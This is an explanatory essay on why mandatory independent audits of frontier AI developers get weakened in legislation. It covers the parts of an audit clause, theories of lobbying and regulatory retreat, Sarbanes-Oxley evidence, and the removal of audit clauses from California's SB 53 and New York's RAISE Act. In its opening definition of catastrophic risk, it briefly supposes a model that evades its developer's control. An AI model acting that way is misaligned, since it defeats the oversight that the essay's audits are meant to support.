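# Why mandatory independent audits of AI developers get weakened in legislation

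## What an audit mandate consists of and where it can be weakened

An audit mandate legally requires a company to undergo an independent audit, in which an outside body examines the company against stated criteria and issues a written conclusion. Companies listed on a stock exchange have long had to have their accounts audited in this way. In recent years, legislators in several American states have tried to extend the idea to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Their bills deal mainly with catastrophic risk. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that term covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This could happen, for example,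 if a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon or evaded its developer's control.

Audit requirements have often failed to become law. California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. California's next attempt, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both became law in 2025 without an audit requirement. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to impose one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden.

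Weakening means any change that removes an audit mandate or loosens its requirements for coverage, timing, independence, depth, publicity or consequences. Removal is easy to spot, but a mandate can also keep its name and lose most of its force. Recognizing that requires knowing what an audit is and what its parts do.

### What counts as an independent audit

People in this field use the words loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats "third-party assessment" as an umbrella for every arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw finer lines. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for computing power. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or an organisation.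 An audit is a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. (Several of these authors work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the field they describe.)

Self-assessment is a company's own declaration that it meets the rules, with no outside check. This creates a conflict of interest because the developer also wants to release its model on time. Brundage and colleagues describe how that puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

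A model evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, but even a rigorous one can leave the company unexamined. An evaluator might establish that a public chatbot refuses to help with a nerve agent, but never learn that staff use a version without those refusals, or that the files containing the model sit on a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for when readers mistake a correct finding about one component for a finding about the company.

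Under government inspection, officials do the auditor's job. SB 53 leans this way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Inspectors do not depend on the company for their fees. The usual worry is that a state government may not be able to hire enough people who understand the technology, which is a large part of the case for private auditors.

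In voluntary outside testing, a developer invites experts in. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists adding capacity to a developer's own testing in busy periods as one function of these experts. This is useful but closer to contracting than to auditing. The developer can also shape the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several laws require developers to describe how they use outside testers. This duty is easy to confuse with a duty to be audited, but a developer can meet it by describing very little.

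Most of the audits in the frontier AI bills are compliance audits. Auditors check whether a company did what the law or its own published rules require, not whether those rules are good enough. Most of these rules are in the developer's safety framework, its published account of how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. A developer that fully follows a weak framework could therefore pass.

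### Seven components

An audit mandate has seven components: who is covered, when the duty starts, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, what criteria and level of assurance apply, who reads the report, and what happens after a bad result. Legislators can change any one of these without changing the others.

An audit mandate defines which developers it covers. In Illinois, the duty applies to large frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have group revenue above $500 million a year. Raising a threshold or adding an exemption weakens this component, and changing a single number can be enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set the revenue threshold in SB 53 at $100 million in July 2025. By September, the threshold for the bill's full duties was $500 million, according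 to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025).

Legislators can also weaken a mandate by delaying its start date. SB 1047 would have started audits in 2026, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 in 2030. A delay keeps the duty in law but gives legislators more time to repeal it before anyone has performed an audit.

In most audit systems, the company chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. Illinois allows this but prohibits either party from holding a financial interest in the other and bans fees that depend on the result. Removing those two prohibitions would make auditors less independent, even if the same firms did the audits. Brundage and colleagues would go further than Illinois by adding waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

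Access limits what an auditor can find. At the lowest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor spends a few weeks querying the model, sees a small amount of internal material, and relies on the company's word for much of the rest. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that this would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months, adds internal decision records and interviews with staff across the company, and might cost $1 million or more. It is the lowest level at which an auditor can expect to catch gaps between policy and practice, though it could still miss a determined fraud. Legislation can weaken the mandate by restricting the auditor to a closed list of documents or by letting the developer decide what is relevant.

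The criteria are what the auditor compares the company with, and the level of assurance is how sure the auditor must be before signing. Professional auditors offer two levels. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to conclude that the company complied in all material respects. Under limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the company did not comply. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* gives the wording of both conclusions. *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the international standard-setter IAASB, equates reasonable assurance with an audit of financial statements and limited assurance with a review. Some risk of a wrong conclusion remains at either level, as the accountancy body ICAEW points out in *Limited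 assurance vs reasonable assurance*.

A legislature weakens this component by narrowing the criteria to the company's own promises, or by accepting limited rather than reasonable assurance. The European Union did the latter for companies' sustainability reports when it dropped a planned move to reasonable assurance, according to *Limited vs reasonable assurance for sustainability reports?*, a guide by the consultancy GreenSutra. The Illinois clause names neither level. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which leaves much to whoever defines those practices for AI.

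An audit report can go to the company's board, a regulator, the public, or all of them in different versions. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required the developer to keep the full report and send the state Attorney General a high-level summary. Illinois requires the developer to publish both a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A legislature can weaken public disclosure by requiring only a summary or by letting developers redact for more reasons.

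The last component is the consequences of a bad result. An audit that finds violations changes little if the developer doesn't have to fix them and faces no penalty. Lowering fines is the most visible way to weaken this component. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

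### How a few words can hollow out a clause

Here is an invented clause, simpler than a real one:

> Each year a large frontier developer shall undergo an independent audit by an auditor the **Agency** selects. The auditor shall have access to all records the **auditor** considers necessary, and shall state whether **the developer followed** its safety framework.

And the same clause after three small edits:

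> Each year, a large frontier developer shall undergo an independent audit by an auditor the **developer** selects. The auditor shall have access to all records the **developer** considers necessary and shall state whether **it noticed the developer departing from** its safety framework.

Suppose the developer released a model over its safety team's written objection, in violation of its own framework. Under the first clause, an auditor the developer did not choose asks for the release records, finds the objection, and has to state that the developer did not follow its framework. Under the second, the developer hires a firm known for being easy to work with and gives it the framework, the published reports and the minutes of some uneventful meetings. The firm reads them carefully and truthfully states that it noticed no departure from the framework. The developer can then announce that it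 has passed an independent audit.

Each edit can be defended. Companies normally choose their own auditors, limits on access protect trade secrets, and negative conclusions are an established practice in the profession. The edits do damage in combination, because a weak conclusion matters most when the auditor has seen little, and the auditor sees little when the client controls the records. Trade secrets can also be protected with a narrower restriction. Illinois gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the developer require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies.

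### The stages at which a text can change

An audit mandate can first be weakened during drafting, when changes leave the least trace. If a sponsor drops an audit clause to win allies before introducing a bill, the public record contains no earlier version to compare it with.

Once a bill is public, committees can amend it to strengthen or weaken it. The Assembly privacy committee added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, with the agreement of the bill's author, and argued that a four-year wait would let a market in AI auditing grow. Members can also amend a bill on the floor, after the expert committee has finished with it. The audit duty was gone by the time the committee held a second hearing that September. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened that hearing by explaining that the Assembly had substantially amended SB 53 since July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing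 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Both chambers must then agree on one text, so in California the first chamber votes on whether to accept the second chamber's changes. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). This vote comes late and covers the whole package, so a senator who objects to the removal of one clause has little choice but to accept it or vote against the bill.

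A governor can veto a bill or use the threat of a veto to bargain for changes. New York formalizes this bargaining through the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a watchdog group's guide, gives the example of a signed law that caps campaign contributions at $2,000 until the amendment raises the cap to $12,000. The governor, the Assembly and the Senate must all consent, but the group knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had blocked. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with California's weaker law. Legislators negotiated some provisions back in.

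An audit mandate can still be weakened after it is signed into law. If the statute leaves terms such as "competence" or "best practices" undefined, an agency with rule-making power can define them strictly or loosely. A later legislature can amend the law, usually with less press attention than the original vote drew. A higher level of government can also override a lower one, which lawyers call preemption. Congress could preempt the Illinois act, just as that act preempts city and county rules by reserving AI regulation to the state (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

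### Measuring a weakening, and what the measurement can prove

The basic method is to compare successive versions of a bill and record, for each of the seven components, whether the new wording is stronger, weaker or neutral. The comparison needs to include intermediate versions. SB 53 had no audit duty on July 8, 2025, gained one later that month, and had lost it by September 5, so comparing only the July 8 text with the final law would miss both the addition and the removal.

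Revisions also tend to loosen some requirements while tightening others. LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, has a marked-up comparison of two drafts of California's AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The earlier draft required auditors to list the kinds of system they were "qualified" to audit, and the revision loosened this to those they were "enrolling" to audit. The revision was stricter about credentials, since auditors had to name the bodies behind them and could no longer list whatever credentials they wished. Comparing drafts component by component is more useful than adding up the changes into a single score, because a bar on result-based fees and a line about credentials differ in importance.

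A careful comparison of a bill's versions can show that the text got weaker, but not why. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and vagueness is a real fault in a law that carries fines. The California committee that wanted audits conceded that commenters had described outside evaluation of AI as immature and short on standards. Legislators may also give up an audit in ordinary bargaining for the votes they need to pass the rest of a bill.

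People who ask for a change for self-interested reasons will offer the same justifications. One partial test is whether the justification supports the specific change. A shortage of auditors is a good reason to start audits later, but not to keep the finished reports secret. Cost could justify exempting a small company, but for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

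It also helps to know who asked for a change, though several parties may have done so. In Illinois, lawmakers made late amendments in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, the developer Anthropic and the state's own emergency management agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments specified the auditor's qualifications and the contents of the audit. Lawmakers also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

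## Who gains and who loses from an audit mandate

An audit mandate imposes a visible cost on a few companies and spreads an uncertain benefit across everyone else. This imbalance largely explains which groups argue over an audit clause and why the people it protects seldom do.

### Few payers and many beneficiaries

The standard account comes from the economist Mancur Olson's book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Its central idea, as the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2018) summarizes it in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, is that small, cohesive groups predictably outdo large "latent" groups, whose members share an interest but have not organized around it. The mechanism is free riding, in which people leave the work to others because they will benefit from a law whether or not they helped to pass it. Nearly everyone in a very large group does this, whereas a single member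 of a small group may have enough at stake to do the work alone.

In a hypothetical case, an audit mandate costs each of five AI developers $4 million a year in fees, staff time and delays, or $20 million in total. If audits lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 2,000, the expected benefit is $50 million a year, which leaves society with a net gain of $30 million. But the $50 million is shared among 100 million people, so each person gains 50 cents a year.

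Suppose that a $500,000 lobbying campaign has a one-in-four chance of getting the clause deleted. To a single developer, the campaign is worth a quarter of $4 million, or $1 million, in the first year alone, so it is worth funding even if the other four developers contribute nothing. A campaign to defend the clause, at the same price and with the same odds of saving it, would be worth $12.5 million to the public, 25 times its cost. But each person's share would be 12.5 cents, which hardly justifies the time it takes to read about the bill.

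The same arithmetic applies when the mandate is a bad idea. If audits lower the chance of disaster by only 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit falls to $10 million, half of what the mandate costs, but the developer's calculation doesn't change. So a successful campaign against an audit clause is weak evidence about whether the clause was worth keeping.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether a few people or many bear the costs, and whether a few or many receive the benefits. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*, describes the four kinds of politics that result. The examples in the table come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a teaching slide from Stanford Graduate School of Business.

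| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

An audit mandate for AI developers starts out as entrepreneurial politics, in which a legislator or campaigner has to organize on behalf of people who won't do it themselves. Audit firms move the contest toward interest-group politics because they earn fees from a mandate and are few enough to lobby for it. Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful private interests oppose a rule in the public interest, the best strategy is sometimes to "fight fire with fire". For an audit bill, that could mean recruiting the firms that hope to sell the audits.

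DeLong cites another reviewer, Peter Schuck, who raised a difficult question about Wilson's scheme: what happens when nobody knows in advance where the costs and benefits will fall? AI audits raise this problem. A developer can get a quote for an audit, but nobody can price the catastrophe it might prevent, and the 1 in 2,000 figure in the example above is made up. Opponents of a mandate can therefore give a committee a dollar figure more easily than supporters can.

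Wilson thought ideas mattered a good deal alongside material interests, including ideas that an agency's executives had learned in college a decade or two earlier. He considered it much too simple to say that regulated industries "capture" their regulators and dictate the results.

### How attention changes the odds

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Coffee argues that strict audit laws can pass despite the advantage of small groups because a major crisis suspends that advantage for a while. In his account, the crisis encourages "political entrepreneurs" to take on the work and expense of organizing a latent group. Once the crisis subsides, the better-organized groups regain control. He calls this cycle the "regulatory sine curve", in which a strict law is followed by equivocal implementation, tepid enforcement, and eventually amendments that cut the law back.

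Coffee traces the cycle back to the South Sea Bubble, a British stock-market crash of 1720, and Molk (2023) notes that Coffee applied it to environmental regulation as well as finance. The cycle's length varies a lot. The American securities laws that followed the 1929 crash remained largely unchanged for about half a century, while the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis, remained so for a few years at most. Regulators drafted elaborate rules on bankers' incentive pay but had adopted none of them when Coffee wrote in 2018. Congress raised the size threshold for the closest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion.

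Part of Coffee's explanation is that the 1929 crash produced memorable villains whose misdeeds the reforms addressed. Dodd-Frank, by contrast, dealt with systemic risk, the danger that one big bank's collapse will bring down others, and few voters care what leverage ratio a bank should have.

Coffee saw Europe as an exception. He thought its fragmented politics slowed both reform and retreat, because no single election could change the European Commission's outlook. His argument looks weaker now that the EU has dropped its plan to move to reasonable assurance for sustainability reports.

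AI audit bills don't fit the curve well. California's legislature passed SB 1047 before any catastrophe of the kind it was meant to prevent, so its supporters could not point to one. The retreat also began earlier than in Coffee's cases, before an audit mandate had become law.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the effect of attention by examining disputes over the control of companies in Europe and Japan. His main finding, stated in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much attention voters and the press give an issue. Culpepper argues that when an issue gets little attention, politicians have no electoral reason to build up expertise or to fight managers who already have it. He considers managers' campaign donations less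 important than quieter sources of influence, such as politicians' deference to managers' expertise.

Audit clauses are nearly ideal for quiet politics. Many voters have a view on whether AI is dangerous, but hardly any have one on whether an audit should provide limited or reasonable assurance. A bill can therefore be in the news every day while the wording of its audit clause gets no attention.

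A decade later, Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, judged that quiet politics was still thriving but that business was less united. Individual large companies, especially technology giants, now have more influence than the associations that used to speak for them. This gives governments an opening when an issue attracts public attention. After the financial crisis, once large British banks saw that the government would impose harsh structural reforms, they stopped presenting a common front and each focused on its own problems.

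### The case that relaxation is repair

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), she argues that laws passed in a financial crisis are often bad. Legislators have to be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they turn to existing proposals, often ones designed for a different problem.

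One of Romano's main examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The act required auditors to report on companies' internal controls. Romano traces that requirement to a 1991 law on banks and says nobody analyzed whether it would suit listed companies of every size. Congress then took eight years to exempt the smallest ones. In her view, crisis laws are too hard to change, so they should expire after a fixed period, perhaps five or six years, unless Congress reenacts them after a review by independent experts.

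Coffee and Romano agree on more than their sharp exchange suggests. Coffee accepts that the internal-controls rule was too costly for smaller companies and that Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold was probably too low. They disagree mainly about who would control a review. Coffee expects the industry to dominate it. Romano replies that congressional hearings attract more press than an agency's rule-making does, and that labor unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on financial rules year-round, not only during crises. She also argues that Coffee contradicts himself by saying the industry dominates the agencies that carry out a law while trusting those agencies to fix the law's flaws.

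Romano's point about organized beneficiaries is stronger for accounting rules than for AI. Pension funds own shares and lose money when a company's accounts are false, but a catastrophe caused by an AI model could fall mostly on people with no stake in the developer. Their position is closer to Coffee's description of systemic risk. He calls it a "political orphan" because even investors' usual representatives may side with the industry, since curbing the risk could also reduce lending and jobs. An expiry date on the audit mandate would make it harder for such a group to keep its protection. The mandate's supporters would have to organize again on a date fixed years earlier, whether or not anyone was still paying attention, while opponents would only have to block a vote.

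### What each party wants

*A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jørgensen, 2009) examines the letters that people sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as it turned the act into detailed rules. The study's 2008 manuscript reports 1,948 letters. Of those from corporate managers and directors, 81 percent opposed the rule in question or asked for delays or exemptions, as did 73 percent of those from business groups such as the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives. By contrast, 79 percent of letters from individual investors and 83 percent of those from investor groups, mostly pension funds, supported the rule in question.

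The fee may be a large AI developer's smallest objection to an audit. An auditor sees trade secrets, can delay a release, and creates a written record that a plaintiff might later use in court. Companies can raise these objections through trade associations without using their own names. The associations can also sue. The Business Roundtable challenged an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors, and a court struck down the rule.

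Small companies have the most persuasive argument against an audit mandate, and it is often true. Part of the cost of an audit is the same for every company, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. In a 2006 survey that Hochberg and colleagues cite, companies reported that complying with Sarbanes-Oxley cost an average of $3.8 million a year. The largest, with revenue above $25 billion, reported about $12 million, less than 0.05 percent of their revenue.

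The argument also works well on the public. Culpepper describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which business associations helped turn opinion against the tax by saying it would kill small and medium-size companies. Large companies can use this argument to protect themselves, so it matters whether a mandate covers small firms at all. A $500 million revenue threshold, for example, excludes most start-ups.

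The audit profession wants the work a mandate would create, but not all of the conditions attached to it. Accountants and their firms wrote most of the comments on Sarbanes-Oxley's auditor-independence rules, and some lobbied against limits on the advisory services they could sell. Liability is probably another reason for resistance, since an auditor who could be sued over a wrong conclusion has good reason to prefer narrow criteria and limited assurance. Legislators who rely on the profession to help pass a mandate may therefore find that it opposes them on the details.

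When a governor or president can veto a bill, lobbyists can focus on persuading one person instead of a majority in two chambers. Governors and presidents also answer for the economy. Culpepper uses "structural power" to mean the influence companies have because a government depends on their investment. He writes that any Irish government has had to consider the demands of Silicon Valley companies because the country built its growth on those companies. A governor whose state hosts the leading AI developers is in a similar position, even before anyone lobbies.

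It is harder to say whether agencies would gain or lose. Wilson, in a passage that DeLong quotes, was struck more by their "defensive, threat-avoiding, scandal minimizing instincts" than by any desire for more power. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, fear approving another thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects, more than they fear delaying a drug that would have saved lives. An agency that had to license AI auditors could expect to be blamed if one of them missed a disaster, so it might write very detailed rules or try to avoid the job. Romano suspects that legislators hand difficult decisions to agencies partly to shift the blame to them.

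Advocacy groups try to do the organizing that the public won't do for itself. In September 2026, twenty organizations asked the leaders of the US Senate for mandatory, independent AI auditing in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. They pointed to that summer's incidents involving AI agents, much as Coffee's political entrepreneurs would. They also asked for binding government safety standards and the protection of state laws. A coalition with several demands may have to rank them when negotiations get difficult, and it could trade away an audit clause.

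### Why a large company might support a mandate

About 9 percent of the corporate letters on Sarbanes-Oxley favored the rule they discussed. The chief executive of at least one large company said openly that he liked the act because its costs fell disproportionately on smaller firms and put them at a disadvantage. Coffee notes that the South Sea Company likewise supported the Bubble Act of 1720, which banned joint-stock companies without a royal charter, because it wanted to get rid of competitors.

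This motive applies only if the law covers the rivals too. Under the Illinois law, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue escapes the audit, so a large developer that supports the law is accepting a cost that its smaller rivals avoid. It might still gain an advantage over its larger rivals. A company that already keeps careful records and pays for outside testing has less to change, and a mandate forces its covered competitors to spend what it is spending anyway. The company may also worry that a careless rival's accident would lead to harsher rules for the whole industry, or hope that a moderate law will prevent a stricter one. Its managers may also believe that audits make a disaster less likely. Company support for the Illinois bill is compatible with all of these motives.

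Whatever its motive, a large developer that supports a mandate makes it much harder for other developers to argue that nobody could comply. Legislators can also see that the industry is divided, which is when Culpepper expects governments to have the most freedom to act.

### What share prices suggest about opponents' motives

Companies that oppose strict audit rules usually cite the cost, but their managers may want to avoid close scrutiny. Hochberg and colleagues tested these two explanations against each other.

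They identified 288 listed companies whose managers or directors had written to the SEC against strict rules. They compared each one with companies that had not written but were similar in size, industry and the ratio of book value to market value. The comparison covered the 24 weeks up to the act's passage in July 2002, as investors came to realize that it would become law. The companies the act affected most should have done worse than their peers if it mainly imposed costs, and better if it mainly restrained managers who were wasting or diverting shareholders' money.

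Companies that had opposed the disclosure rules, which included the internal-controls requirement, outperformed their peers by about 0.29 percentage points a week, or roughly 7 percent over the whole period. This lead had not reversed by the end of 2004, well into the compliance period.

About 90 percent of the 1,948 letters, counting every type of writer, reached the SEC after the act had passed. The study's result therefore depends on investors having guessed beforehand which companies the act would affect most. There is some evidence that they could, since the objectors had recognizable traits and share prices did not react when the letters arrived.

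The objectors tended to be large, profitable, slow-growing companies with poor corporate governance scores, where managers have plenty of spare cash and weak supervision. Their audit fees, relative to their market value, rose no faster than those of comparable companies, so unusually high costs do not explain why these companies objected. In a related test, companies that had lobbied against two SEC reforms in 1992 were more likely to be involved in a scandal later.

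The study is better evidence about the opponents than about the act. It compares two groups of companies that both had to comply, so it cannot show directly whether shareholders as a whole gained. Hochberg and colleagues estimated the total with some added assumptions, but the result depended on the discount rate, which sets how heavily future costs count today. They estimated a gain of $92 billion at a 10 percent rate and a loss of $47 billion at 5 percent. The objectors were also mostly large companies, so the results provide little evidence about small firms, whose complaints about cost may have been sincere. The researchers also found no significant gain among companies that had opposed the auditor-independence rules.

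The result may not carry over directly to AI, because Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to protect shareholders from managers, so its benefits could show up in share prices. A safety audit of an AI developer would largely protect outsiders, so a mandate could be well worth having even if the developer's shareholders lost from it. The comparison of audit fees is easier to apply to AI. The developers that object most loudly to the cost of an audit may be the ones that would pay the most relative to their size, which is worth checking.

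### Four predictions

If these accounts are right, the history of audit bills should bear out the following predictions.

1. Most weakening will happen where few people are watching, such as in late amendments, private negotiations with a governor, and agency rule-making. Culpepper's theory would be in trouble if legislators mostly removed audits in well-publicized votes.
2. Mandates will survive more often when large companies disagree among themselves, or when some organized group stands to earn money from the audits. A mandate that survived against a united industry, with no such group behind it, would count against Olson.
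3. If relaxation is mostly repair, as Romano argues, it will follow hardship: small companies will get exemptions or extra time, and large ones will keep the full duty. Relief for companies that can easily afford an audit would fit Coffee's account better.
4. Where auditors are a mandate's main allies, the duty to be audited will outlast the rules on auditors' independence and liability. A profession that defended those rules as firmly as it defended the work would prove this one wrong.

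## How audit clauses were removed from bills in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York included an audit requirement in three frontier AI bills in 2024 and 2025. Newsom vetoed one, and the other two became law without the requirement. The table shows the strongest version of each clause. The California details come mainly from two staff analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), one written for a July hearing and the other for September. The New York details come from the bill as introduced, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

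| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | RAISE Act (New York, March 2025) | SB 53 (California, July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First audit due** | 2026 | Within a year or so of the bill becoming law | 2030 |
| **What the auditor checks** | Compliance with the bill | Compliance with the bill's safety and transparency duties, plus internal controls | Substantial compliance with the developer's own protocol |
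| **What the public sees** | Redacted records | A redacted report | Anonymized, aggregated findings |
| **How it ended** | Veto, September 2024 | Amendment before passage, June 2025 | Amendment before passage, August 2025 |

### SB 1047 and the reasons for the veto

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To check compliance, an auditor would have had to judge whether a developer's precautions were reasonable, which is harder than checking whether the developer followed its own plan. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have helped set the auditing standards.

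The public fight was mostly about other parts of the bill. Opponents such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress warned that its liability provisions would stifle small companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They also claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail if someone misused their products.

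Newsom's main objection was to the bill's scope. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted long passages of the message, none of which mention audits.

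Newsom's veto is poor evidence that he objected to audits as such. One could extrapolate an objection from some of his reasoning, because an auditor would have had little basis for judging a developer's precautions if nobody yet knew which models were dangerous.

### The working group's advice

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, led it with Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their final report, published in June 2025, they called third-party risk assessment "essential".

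The group argued that developers cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology on their own. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for problems, far more than any company could hire, and they bring backgrounds that developers' staff lack. Publishing and verifying safety practices might also start a "race to the top", because everyone could see which company was cutting corners. The group cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harms, and suggested that stronger outside assessment could have helped governments act on them earlier.

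The privacy committee's staff took this as support for mandatory audits, but the working group was writing mainly about outsiders who assess the risks of models. It contrasted them with "second-party contractors" and valued their lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. An audit firm that a developer hires every year has such an entanglement. The report therefore supports outside scrutiny in general better than it supports the audit clause that went into SB 53.

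### SB 53 gains an audit clause and loses it six weeks later

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. When it reached the privacy committee in July 2025, it relied on disclosure and whistleblowers. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote in support that the bill carried out four of the working group's recommendations: published safety protocols, published risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Audits were not on that list, but the committee proposed adding them to the bill and Wiener agreed.

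The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Few firms were able to audit AI developers, but the committee's staff thought government should help markets grow when they serve the public and economic forces don't support them. The staff also argued that a fixed date in law would give future auditors a reason to prepare.

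The staff also described the audit duty in New York's RAISE Act as arguably the most significant difference between the two bills, and took the act's passage as a sign of how important auditing might be. But New York's legislature had passed the act a month earlier without an audit duty, and the staff's footnote links to a previous version of the bill.

The California audit clause was modest even before it was cut. The auditor would have checked for "substantial" compliance and, usefully, reported any part of the protocol too vague to check. The audit team would have needed experts in corporate compliance and in model safety. But the summaries sent to the Attorney General were exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General's annual report would have included only anonymized descriptions of them, so a customer could not have found out which developer had failed. An auditor who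 misled the state would have faced a fine of at most $10,000.

The committee approved the bill with the new clause 10–0 on July 16, according to the roll call on LegiScan. On August 29, the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it 11–1 with further amendments. Transformer reported the following week that those amendments had removed the audit requirement.

The Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills cost the state, removed the audit clause. Cost is unlikely to explain the cut, because developers would have hired the auditors and the state would mainly have received summaries and reported on them. The committee was also a place where a clause could be removed with little public attention, as Culpepper's account of low-salience politics would predict. The committee that had argued for audits did not see the bill again until September 11, two days before it cleared the legislature.

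### What else was cut, and who stood where

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes to the bill made "to address opposition concerns". The loss of the audits came first. The other twelve, with related ones grouped together, were:

- The revenue threshold for the full set of duties rose to $500 million, and models below the computing threshold dropped out altogether.
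- The Attorney General lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology would instead make recommendations to the legislature.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of safety incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They would send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office.
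- The ban on false or misleading statements gained an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.
- Simpler "frontier AI frameworks" replaced the safety protocols and applied only to large developers.
- Definitions became narrower, and new exemptions covered publicly available information, lost equity value and lawful federal activity.
- Cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models.

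Removing the audits made several of these cuts more damaging. Without auditors, the state would learn that a developer had ignored its own framework mainly from employees or incident reports, and the same amendments limited both sources. The committee's staff noted that outside testers and auditors would no longer have whistleblower protection. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, only if the theft led to death or injury.

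The disclosure requirements for voluntary outside testing were also reduced. The July 8 text required a developer to disclose how much access outside assessors had before release, whether they were independent, and what restrictions the developer had placed on them. The September text required only a summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A reader might not be able to tell from that summary how closely the developer had managed the evaluators' work.

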